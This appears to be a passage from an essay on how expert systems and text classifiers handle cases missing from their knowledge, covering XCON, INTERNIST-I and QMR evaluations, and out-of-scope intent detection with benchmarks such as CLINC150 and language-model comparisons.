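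XCON also caught some requests that no added part could satisfy. If an order had more than two memory controllers, XCON set the extra ones aside and wrote a note to the salesperson about the limit. McDermott does not describe what happened when an order named a part with no entry in the database. A program can easily detect a failed lookup, but a wrong entry is much harder to detect because the lookup succeeds.

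An unforeseen combination of known parts was more dangerous. If nobody had written a rule for the exceptional case, XCON applied the general rule and produced a diagram that looked like any other. During development, experts would look at such a diagram and ask how the program could possibly have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once someone explained it, but when McDermott had pressed the same experts for exceptions beforehand, they had typically replied that there were no more.

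XCON had no way to detect these gaps. Each subtask originally had a rule to test whether its goal had been achieved, but the tests turned out to be unnecessary, and McDermott dropped about 100 such rules when he rewrote the program in 1980. XCON moved on when no more rules applied. This works well as long as the rules are complete. If they aren't, the program can't distinguish running out of knowledge from finishing the job, and it presents a wrong result as if it were right.

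There were probably many such cases. When McDermott ran 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied to every order and another third applied to none. Experts had supplied the unused rules for situations that did not arise in those orders. Situations the experts had forgotten could be just as rare, and a small test would miss them too.

People caught the errors. The technical editor who had previously configured these machines became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before the technicians used them. If the supervisor missed an error, the technicians could still find it when a part didn't fit. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), which describes a later program at AT&T, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues point out that an invalid configuration cannot be assembled.

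When an error got through, DEC lost time and money. Customers paid once their machines were running, so Bobrow and colleagues count the wait for additional parts as the main harm. Six to nine months could pass between an order and its assembly, so DEC began running XCON at some sales offices on the day of the order, when there was still time to correct the order. None of these accounts gives the cost of a single wrong order, but the harm was clearly much smaller than that of two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera.

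### What counted as correct

| Period | Rules | Orders | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1979 | about 750 | 50 | 12 mistakes |
| December 1979–April 1980 | 772 | over 300 | 9 unacceptable configurations |
| May–December 1980 | about 500, rising to 850 | not given | problem reports on about 40% of orders |
| By 1986 | about 3,500 | 80,000 | 95–98% accuracy, or "over 97 percent" of VAX-11 orders configured |

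In a formal trial, six experts examined XCON's output for 50 of DEC's most recent orders, in groups of ten. If no order contained more than one of the 12 mistakes, XCON got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned finer details than the human editors worked out. McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the faults and reran the failed orders until all of them came out right. The reruns showed that the corrections worked, but not how XCON would do on the next 50 orders.

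DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon afterwards, and the nine failures in over 300 orders seemed to support that. Then the factories began to file problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong entries in the parts database, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data people typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three were faults in XCON itself, so roughly 24% of orders had a problem that XCON caused.

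The 3% and 24% figures are hard to reconcile. The standards may have differed, since experts judged the earlier configurations for acceptability, while a factory could report anything that looked wrong. McDermott's group had also rewritten the program, orders had become more complex, and more factories had started using XCON. McDermott attributed the poor results to inexperience, because XCON had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. I think the 24% is the better guide to how a newly tested system of this kind performs in ordinary use, since it comes from the people who had to build the machines.

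The figures for 1986 are less informative. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that XCON "configures" over 97% of VAX-11 orders, which could mean coverage or accuracy. A university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives the figure of 80,000 orders and describes the 95–98% as accuracy. Neither source explains who judged the results. Even at that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the 80,000 orders would be configured incorrectly.

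The sources also disagree about the size of the catalogue. Bobrow and colleagues put it at about 4,000 parts in early 1980, while McDermott put it at 420. McDermott is probably right, since he built the program. The larger number may come from DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts as the VAX.

### Keeping up with the catalogue

XCON had about 250 rules when McDermott first demonstrated it in April 1979 and about 750 by that September. Handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year, and Wright and colleagues give a DEC estimate of 40–50%. Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day.

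Many of these changes covered new products or tasks rather than correcting mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues classified 2,500 rules that DEC had added by 1986. Somewhat under 40% made major refinements to XCON's knowledge and about 10% made minor ones. Another 35% covered new types of computer, and 15% extended XCON's job, for example to floor layouts. Even if XCON's knowledge of the catalogue was entirely correct, it could become wrong when DEC released a new disk drive.

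But DEC designed the new products itself, so XCON's maintainers could see these changes coming, whereas MYCIN's designers had no warning of *Legionella*. In October 1980, two of XCON's maintainers extended the program to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues found that a configurator has to change in step with the products, on a schedule its programmers don't control, and that early notice from the products' designers helps.

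A rough calculation suggests how quickly XCON would have declined without this work. An average order in 1980 used about 200 configuration rules. If 1% of all the rules were out of date, scattered at random, only about 13% of orders would avoid them all (0.99^200). At a rate of half the rules a year, 1% would go out of date in about a week. The real decline would have been slower, because changes cluster around new products and many only add something. Still, the estimate helps explain why Polit warned that an expert system without updates quickly becomes obsolete.

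Maintenance was therefore expensive. By the end of 1980, DEC had twelve people working on XCON. Most had no AI experience, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take it over. By 1986 DEC had spent more than 50 person-years on the program and had nearly cancelled it three times. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. According to the lecture page, XCON saved $25 million a year, enough to pay for a team of that size many times over. But Soloway and colleagues found XCON increasingly hard to change, although it still performed satisfactorily, and DEC was already writing a successor in a new rule language.

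### How much of the success came from narrowness

XCON is the best historical case for a narrow scope. It did one job for years, at a scale MYCIN never approached, and apparently did it better than the people who had done it before. McDermott was sure that choosing a small domain had mattered. The team had almost started with the PDP-11, which had many more parts and vaguer constraints, and McDermott thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if it had.

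However, DEC's three earlier attempts at the same general problem had failed. Bobrow and colleagues partly blame the conventional way those programs were written, which made them hard to understand and change. So a narrow task wasn't enough without a program that people could keep correcting.

XCON's later history also counts against narrowness as the main explanation. In 1980 it handled one model of computer, and then two, with real faults in about a quarter of orders. By 1986 it handled the whole VAX-11 line and the PDP-11, and its reported accuracy was above 95%. Its scope grew several times over while errors became rarer. The "over 97 percent" figure covers only VAX-11 orders, so XCON may have done worse on the PDP-11, but the wider scope evidently didn't make it worse at its original job.

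I think it mattered more that XCON's catalogue was closed than that it was small. MYCIN had fewer rules than XCON and was at least as specialised, but its list of organisms only approximated what a patient might have. DEC's list of parts was complete because DEC wrote it. If a part was missing from XCON's database, somebody at DEC could look it up and enter it.

The other advantage was that people could tell when XCON was wrong. Specialists often disagreed about whether MYCIN's prescriptions were acceptable, but the six experts who checked XCON returned a list of 12 specific mistakes, all easy to fix. The problem reports of 1980 were embarrassing, but they led to about 100 new rules. If no one had checked the diagrams, the same faults would have reached the assembly floor, and the maintainers would have had much less to learn from.

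Checking XCON's configurations took a lot of skilled labour, which the program was meant to save. The experts in the 1979 trial needed eight hours for their first order, two for the second and about one for each of the others. A working machine also didn't prove that the configuration was a good one. If XCON had added a cabinet that the customer didn't need, the technicians could still have assembled the computer without trouble, and the customer would have paid too much.

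AT&T's program, PROSE, moved part of the checking into the software. Like XCON, it could generate a configuration, but it could also test whether a customer's parts list was valid and detect contradictory combinations of features. PROSE could therefore reject a bad order even if a technical editor had not noticed the problem. However, it used the same product knowledge to generate configurations and to check them, so if an engineer had entered a wrong limit for a circuit board, PROSE could produce a bad configuration and then accept it as valid.

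## Four diagnostic programs tested on diseases missing from their knowledge

Nobody can list every disease the way DEC could list every part it sold, but researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tried to get close. In the 1970s they built INTERNIST-I, a program meant to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine, the branch that treats adults mostly without surgery. Buchanan called it the most notable exception to the narrowness of expert systems, and noted that it achieved its breadth by using fairly shallow associations between diseases and symptoms.

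INTERNIST-1 was intended to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that 15 person-years of work had produced entries for about 500 diseases, an estimated 70–75% of the field's major diagnoses. By that estimate, at least a quarter of the major diagnoses were beyond the program's competence.

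### How the program scored a disease

Each disease had a profile, a list of the findings that physicians had reported in patients with it. Every finding in a profile carried two ratings, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. A third rating, the same for all diseases, expressed how badly the finding needs an explanation. INTERNIST-I converted the ratings into points:

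| Rating | Finding present and in the profile (by how strongly it suggests the disease) | Finding in the profile but absent (by how common it is in the disease) | Finding present but not in the profile (by how much it needs explaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient may have alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking. Recent drinking and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin add 10 points each, and jaundice adds 4. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but this one doesn't, which subtracts 15 points. The patient also has a moderately important finding that isn't in the disease's profile, which subtracts another 10. The total is −1.

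That score could still be enough for a diagnosis, because the program compared each disease only with its competitors. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. INTERNIST-I concluded that the patient had the leading disease if that disease had no competitor or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise it asked more questions. After each conclusion it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could never withdraw a conclusion.

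If INTERNIST-I ran out of useful questions, it could defer, listing the competing diseases by score and reporting that it could not choose between them. This counted as abstaining, but only from the choice among the listed diseases. If the leading disease was already close to the 90-point margin, the program relaxed its criteria and diagnosed it anyway. Missing facts could therefore lower INTERNIST-I's threshold for a diagnosis, whereas MYCIN warned the physician when too many facts were missing.

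### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on case records from Massachusetts General Hospital published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. In these records an invited physician, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before the pathologist reveals the answer. The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease came first.

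| | Correct, definite | Correct, tentative | Missed | Wrong diagnoses given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-I | 17 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Hospital clinicians | 23 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Discussants | 29 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I found 58% of the diagnoses, while the clinicians found 65% and the discussants 81%. It was no more prone to false diagnoses than the physicians. It stated only five of its 11 false diagnoses as definite, while the clinicians stated eight of theirs as definite and the discussants 11. The team still judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

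The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once INTERNIST-I concluded that a patient had a disease, it used that disease to explain every finding in the disease's profile, but the profiles included causes of the disease as well as its effects. In one case, the program attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps cause that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate explanation.

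INTERNIST-I also could not reason about anatomy. In one patient, a swollen pancreas was pressing on the stomach, but the program could not distinguish this from pressure by the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer. It did not represent the order of events and often did not represent severity. It worked on one group of competing diseases at a time, which its designers called tunnel vision.

All these failures involved diseases in the program's knowledge base, because the team had removed the other cases. The team reviewed 42 consecutive records and rejected the 23 in which at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. The program could not diagnose a disease that it had no entry for, so such a case "would not be a fair test for the system".

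Excluding patients who had a disease missing from INTERNIST-I's knowledge was a reasonable way to study the program's reasoning, but it makes 58% too high as an estimate of what a physician would have seen. If the program had found 58% of the diagnoses it covered and none of the others, it would have found only 41–44% of all major diagnoses. Even that range may be too high, because the exclusion probably removed some of the most complicated patients. The missing diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the others, but a patient with many diseases is more likely to have one that is missing.

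In *Diagnostic Support*, a commentary on the evaluation, Van Ginneken (1999) objected that a test also has to be fair to the user. When a disease isn't on the program's list, the physician cannot readily tell whether the program rejected it, which is evidence against the disease, or had no entry for it, which is not evidence either way.

### Four programs and 105 patients

In the mid-1980s, Miller and a colleague, Fred Masarie, turned INTERNIST-I into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer and kept the same knowledge base. QMR soon had commercial rivals, including DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. By the late 1990s, QMR covered over 600 diseases.

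Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) compared the four programs in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and obtained a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts produced their own list for every case.

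The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% of cases for the weakest program and 71% for the strongest, so the programs missed it in roughly 30 to 50 of the 105 cases. This standard is more lenient than the one used in 1982, when the right disease had to come first. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, the correct diagnosis appeared in the first five or ten entries in only about 35–45% of cases.

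The experts considered only 19–37% of the programs' suggestions relevant, and the programs on average reproduced less than half of the experts' own lists. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant and had not thought of.

These shares cover all 105 cases, whether or not a program had an entry for the disease. A second share, counting only the cases whose disease is in the knowledge base, would be higher, and the two are related simply:

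share correct over all cases = share of cases whose disease is in the knowledge base × share correct among those cases

The gap between the two shares measures how much a program loses because entries are missing, rather than because it reasons badly about the entries it has. If a program's knowledge base contained the right disease in 75% of the cases, the upper estimate for INTERNIST-I, and the program was correct in 52% of all cases, it would have been correct in 69% of the cases it covered. About 26 of its 50 misses would be diseases it had no entry for, and the other 24 would be diseases it had an entry for but failed to list. A program with the same coverage that was correct in 71% of all cases would have been correct in 95% of the cases it covered, and nearly all of its misses would come from missing entries.

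Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reanalyzed the same cases. In all four programs, a correct diagnosis was significantly related to whether the disease was in the knowledge base, but not to the length of the program's list of diagnoses.

Better scoring can fix some missed diagnoses, but a disease missing from the knowledge base needs a new entry. Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the reading for one disease profile took two to four weeks of full-time work. At that rate, the 170 to 210 diseases that INTERNIST-I apparently lacked in 1982 would have taken about six to sixteen person-years. The INTERNIST-I project could also add newly recognized diseases. For Legionnaires' disease, which MYCIN never covered, it could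 assemble a first profile from scattered case reports, and Myers, the project's senior physician, reviewed the profile from scratch in 1980 when larger studies appeared. Until someone added a disease, though, the program gave no sign that it was missing.

### Ranking when the right answer is missing

A ranking always puts some candidate first. In INTERNIST-I, a disease's initial score depended only on its own profile and the patient's findings, so deleting the patient's true disease from the knowledge base would not change the initial scores of the others. Each disease ranked below it would move up one place, and the physician would see a list in the usual form.

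Removing the correct disease from INTERNIST-I's knowledge base could make the program settle on a diagnosis sooner. If the true disease scores 120, a similar disease 100 and a third 5, the leader is only 20 points ahead, so the program asks questions to separate the first two. Without the true disease, the similar one leads by 95 points, which exceeds the required margin of 90, and the program immediately diagnoses it. The program compares the leader only with diseases in its knowledge base, so the lead can grow when the strongest rival is missing. MYCIN's certainty factors had a related weakness, although they scored each organism separately.

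To signal that the true disease might be missing from its knowledge, a program needs to measure how well its best candidate fits the patient, regardless of the other candidates. INTERNIST-I could have used its lists of the findings that each disease failed to explain, and it printed the list for the top-ranked disease. But when a patient has several diseases, any one of them will normally leave some findings unexplained. In the team's sample consultation, the program set aside 15 findings while it considered a chronic liver disease. It later attributed two of them, a flapping tremor and raised ammonia in the blood, to a complication of that disease.

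As with MYCIN, when a patient's disease is missing, the listed diseases may still explain most of the findings. Miller gives an average of 85 findings per profile, so with about 500 profiles and 3,550 different findings, the average finding would appear in about a dozen profiles. A minimum score would probably catch the most unusual cases but miss those that resemble a listed disease, which are the most likely to receive a plausible wrong diagnosis.

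### The physician as pilot

By 1990 the developers had stopped trying to make the program reach the right answer alone. Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that the early designers had used an overambitious model, which helped explain why so few physicians used the programs. The oracle in the title is a program that takes the facts of a case and returns a diagnosis. Miller later said that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is difficult, and a full consultation with INTERNIST-I took 60 to 90 minutes.

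QMR was a set of tools for a physician who was already thinking about the patient. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) calls the user the program's "pilot" and argues that evaluations should measure the physician and program together. A physician could enter a suspected disease and see which findings supported it, which expected ones were absent and which were worth checking next. The physician could also enter a few findings and ask what might connect them. For a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining first.

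On this view, a list that omits the true disease is an incomplete set of suggestions rather than a wrong answer. The programs in the 1994 study listed two extra relevant diagnoses per case, which is good evidence that such suggestions can help. Berner and colleagues similarly recommended the programs for physicians who can use the relevant information and ignore the rest.

At least 63% of the suggestions in that study were irrelevant, and the physician has to recognise them before they lead to unnecessary tests. The physician also needs to understand the program. When the team taught QMR at a medical conference, many physicians expected functions it didn't have and overlooked some of those it offered. Miller found that an hour's lecture was not enough even for very capable clinicians, who needed individual instruction and practice on their own problems. He suspected that QMR's sales eventually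 faltered because users were inadequately trained.

The hardest task for the physician is noticing that a disease is missing from the program's list. QMR let users browse its index of diseases, so a physician who suspected a particular disease could check whether the program covered it. But the physician had to think of the disease first, and such a program is most valuable when the physician hasn't. Van Ginneken called this a paradox, because users who can reliably tell that the program covers their problem don't need it to define the problem, while other users don't know how far to trust it. She added that nobody calls a textbook dangerous for omitting a disease. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a reader who looks up a missing disease finds no entry, while a physician who enters its symptoms into QMR gets a list of other diseases.

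A trial by Friedman (1999) tested how well physicians used diagnostic programs. After training, 216 faculty members, senior residents and final-year medical students assessed difficult cases, first on their own and then with Iliad or QMR. Their own lists of diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of about one case in 17.

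## Classifiers and question-answering models that can decline

QMR ranked some disease first on its list even when the patient's disease was missing from the list. The text classifiers in voice assistants and customer-service chatbots have the same weakness, although they learn from examples rather than following hand-written rules. They are much easier to study because a researcher can run thousands of queries through a classifier in minutes and count how many out-of-scope ones it accepts, which nobody did with MYCIN.

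An assistant of this kind can handle a fixed set of requests, called intents, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. Speech recognition turns the customer's voice into text. A neural network called an encoder converts the text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer combines those numbers into one score per intent. The assistant then carries out the intent with the highest score.

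The classifier's final layer has outputs only for the intents it was trained on. Even a string of random letters gets a score for every intent, and one of those scores has to be the highest. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, on 75 intents. It correctly classified 96.8% of test queries for those intents, but got every query for 75 other intents wrong because it had no output for any of the right answers.

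Some much older language programs could decline to answer with almost no extra design work. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, mention SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that detected sentences it could not parse. A neural encoder produces an output for any input, so its designers have to add the ability to decline.

### Softmax confidence

The usual starting point is the classifier's own confidence. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%:

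probability of an intent = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all intents

The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Suppose a bank's assistant has only three intents, and three customers type the queries below. The scores are invented.

| Query | Scores (balance, transfer, lost card) | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "How much is in my savings?" | 6, 3, 2.5 | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% |
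| "How do I keep my balance on a bike?" | 1, −2, −2.5 | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% |
| "Will it rain tomorrow?" | 1, 0, 0 | 57.6%, 21.2%, 21.2% |

With a threshold of 80%, the assistant declines the weather question but answers the bike question with an account balance. Every score for the bike question is 5 points lower than for the savings question, which is a fair sign that nothing fits it well. But softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which are the same for both questions, so it gives them the same confidence. INTERNIST-I's 90-point margin had a similar flaw.

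A threshold still catches many outside queries, because unfamiliar text often produces fairly even scores, as in the weather example. Before 2019, researchers had few public collections of queries they could use to measure how many it catches.

### CLINC150

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and another 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents. Paid online workers wrote all of the queries in the style of requests to an assistant. "Send a text to mom saying I'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not.

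They compared three ways of detecting out-of-scope queries. The extra-intent method adds "out of scope" as a 151st intent and trains the classifier on examples of it. The threshold method declines when softmax confidence is too low. The two-stage method first uses a separate classifier to detect out-of-scope queries, then passes only the in-scope ones to the intent classifier. The results below are for BERT, the encoder that did best on in-scope queries. Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system identified as such.

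| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra intent, 100 outside examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra intent, 250 outside examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two-stage, 250 outside examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two-stage, 250 outside examples and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Rasa, an open-source toolkit for building assistants, had the highest out-of-scope recall of any classifier, at 66%, with an in-scope accuracy of about 91%. With the threshold method, BERT mishandled about 4% of in-scope queries and 48% of out-of-scope ones, so a test on in-scope queries alone would have made it seem much more reliable than it was.

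Part of this gap probably came from how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They chose the value with the best overall score on a validation set of 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so a stricter threshold that caught many more out-of-scope queries could still score worse if it rejected a few dozen legitimate ones. They considered these false refusals the lesser problem, because the user can try again, whereas a missed out-of-scope query gets a completely wrong response.

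### Predicting the model's own errors

Kamath, Jia and Liang studied question answering, where the edge of a domain is less definite. Their model, also based on BERT, answered a question about a passage by picking out words from it. They trained it on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mixture of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia questions with snippets of web pages.

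The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right. On four of the five unfamiliar datasets it got between 40% and 48% right, and on the fifth it got 18%. Declining every unfamiliar question would therefore have lost many correct answers. The system needed to estimate whether each answer was right, wherever the question came from.

Softmax confidence gave a poor estimate because it meant different things for the two kinds of question. When it was 60%, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time elsewhere. Any single threshold was therefore too strict for familiar questions or too lax for unfamiliar ones. The remedy was a calibrator, a second, much simpler model that predicts whether the first one is right. Kamath and colleagues built it as follows:

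1. They trained the question-answering model on SQuAD and then left it unchanged.
2. They collected 1,600 SQuAD questions that they had kept out of training, and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets.
3. They ran the model on all 3,200 and marked each answer right or wrong.
4. They trained the calibrator to predict those marks from seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest softmax probabilities.
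5. For each new question, the system used the calibrator's estimate as its confidence and declined if the estimate fell below a threshold.

The unfamiliar half of the test always came from a dataset that was used for neither model. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of a known outside dataset with an unknown one. The table shows coverage when the threshold keeps accuracy on the answered questions at 80% or 90%.

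| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a known outside dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The bottom row is calculated from the model's accuracy on the whole mixture, which was about 60%. A perfect selector would give all the correct answers, then add wrong ones until accuracy fell to 80%. Its coverage would then be 60% divided by 0.8, or about 75%.

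The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between softmax and perfect selection at 80% accuracy, but only 18% at 90%, where most questions would still have gone unanswered. Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 5.4 points over softmax, and including the outside examples added only another 2.4.

### When the real outside is different

With only in-scope examples, a developer can set a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of in-scope queries, but cannot tell how many out-of-scope queries will also score above it. Estimating that number requires out-of-scope examples too. The range of possible out-of-scope queries is unlimited, however, and any sample includes only the kinds that somebody thought to collect.

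Adding outside examples may not help if they are a poor sample. In the CLINC150 experiment, the Wikipedia sentences gave the two-stage detector far more outside examples, but BERT's recall fell from 46.5% to 40.4%, though some weaker classifiers improved. An encyclopedia sentence is easy to tell from a request to an assistant, so a detector can learn that difference without learning which requests the assistant supports. Realistic examples take more work to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked workers for queries outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the results were outside, and people who knew all the intents had to check them.

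Kamath and colleagues also found that their calibrator, which beat softmax in every pairing, gained most when the known outside dataset was like the unknown one. Using either of two trivia datasets as the known one helped with the other, because both used web snippets as passages. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful clues, partly because it differs so much between datasets. I doubt that this would carry over well to a deployed system, where a user's unfamiliar question may come with a passage of ordinary length.

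They also tested their method on questions that look like ordinary SQuAD questions but have no answer in the passage. It scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always making the more common choice. A score that responds mainly to unfamiliarity is little help in detecting familiar-looking questions that have no answer.

Near-scope queries cause similar trouble. To create them, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, took the 15 banking intents in CLINC150 and removed five that were close in meaning to some of the others. For instance, questions about a bill's due date became out of scope, while questions about its amount stayed in scope. For comparison, they used CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries, which were more distant in meaning.

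With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa classified 83.8% of the in-scope queries correctly in both tests. It rejected 97.0% of the distant out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the near-scope ones. In a larger set with 50 banking intents in scope and ten examples of each, it rejected 94.0% of the distant queries and 79.1% of the near-scope ones. In-scope accuracy also fell, from 70.3% in the distant test to 59.7% in the near-scope test, because the best threshold for near-scope queries rejected more in-scope queries.

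More training data did not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the in-scope examples, its confidence rose on near-scope queries too. Shared vocabulary was not the only cause either. They hid the five words most often shared by the due-date and amount queries, which reduced one question about a water bill to little more than "what day" and "my water". RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-amount intent with 84% confidence.

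For a bank's assistant, CLINC150 mostly tests the easier kind of rejection. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found that four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. Some of the rest may be close to intents in the dataset's other eight domains.

### Language models with a list of intents

Those experiments are now outdated, since a developer can list the intents in a language model's prompt and allow it to reply "out of scope". This needs no training examples, and the developer can change the list at any time. In the experiment with two sets of 75 intents, RoBERTa scored zero on the unfamiliar set, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, scored about 94% on both.

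Rodrigues and Vas also ran the two models on the full CLINC150 test set. Haiku caught 85.6% of the outside queries and RoBERTa 58.1%, and they concluded that the language model is far better at abstaining. Converting their percentages into counts gives a more mixed picture:

| | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries accepted (of 1,000) | 419 | 144 |
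| In-scope queries declined (of 4,500) | about 10 | about 160 |
| In-scope queries given the wrong intent | about 170 | about 330 |
| All errors | about 600 | about 630 |

Haiku made slightly more errors in total than RoBERTa. It wrongly refused more in-scope queries but accepted far fewer out-of-scope ones. That tradeoff is good if acting on the wrong request is harmful and most users know less than the designers about what the assistant can do, but bad if nearly all queries are in scope. Almost a fifth of the queries in this test set are out of scope. If only 2% were, RoBERTa would make far fewer errors overall than Haiku.

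The comparison may also understate what a specialised classifier can do. RoBERTa learned "out of scope" as an extra intent from only 250 of its 15,250 training examples, so its training did little to favour that label. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) instead measures how well confidence ranks in-scope queries above outside ones. Given a random query of each kind from CLINC150, a fine-tuned BERT assigns higher confidence to the in-scope one 97.5% of the time, and a larger fine-tuned encoder does so 98.9% of the time. No model that wasn't trained on the task exceeded about 93%. So a small classifier with plenty of labelled examples can still be the best detector of distant queries, if its threshold is well chosen.

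Rafe and Das then tested thresholds on 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope queries. They gave each model the 150 intents, with no "out of scope" option, and set its threshold to keep the error rate on accepted in-scope queries near 5%. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option without writing text, accepted 31% of the out-of-scope queries. Kev-9B, an open model of the same type, accepted 1.5% of them but also declined 39% of the in-scope queries.

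Google's Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate of the untrained models on in-scope queries, at about 94%, but it also accepted many out-of-scope queries. It accepted 33% of them when it stated its probabilities in writing, and 65.5% when the researchers calculated the probabilities from the likelihood the model gave each option. In the calculated version, it put at least 99.9% on its top choice in 96% of cases, so its confidence varied too little for a threshold to be of much use.

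Adding "out of scope" to the list helped considerably. Jev chose it for 58.5% of the outside queries and only 0.3% of the in-scope ones. With a threshold added, Jev accepted 19.5% of the outside queries instead of 31%, while still handling 92.5% of the in-scope ones. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B chose "out of scope" for 86% to 88% of the outside queries, and with a threshold it accepted only 3.5% of them. The best recall in 2019 was 66%, so this is a large improvement on distant queries. The strongest models of late 2026, which neither study tested, may do better still.

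Smaller or older models often ignored the option. Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B chose it for at most 30% of the outside queries, and several models of two billion parameters or fewer chose it for at most 16.5%. Without such an option, language models can behave much like classifiers. *In a Few Words* (2025) cites an experiment in which Xu and colleagues removed the correct label from the list, and the models still tended to pick a wrong one.

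The same benchmark offers some support for narrow scopes. Jev sorted 99.0% of in-scope queries correctly with five intents to choose from and 91.3% with 150. Gemma's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 94.2% over the same range. But the right intent was always on the list. A real assistant with five intents would also receive some of the requests that belong to the other 145, so it would have more out-of-scope requests to detect and decline than an assistant that handled all 150.

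### Real users and near-scope requests

Performance is lower on logs from real chatbots. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 6,492 utterances from a deployed system with 42 intents. A small classifier handles queries that look familiar, and doubtful ones go to a language model with eight billion parameters. The language model also receives the classifier's three best guesses and can reject all three.

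They fine-tuned the language model without collecting any out-of-scope queries. For each in-scope example, they made a copy with three wrong intents as the candidates and "out of scope" as the correct reply. When the language model handled every query, this raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and also improved in-scope accuracy. But precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the queries marked out of scope were actually in scope.

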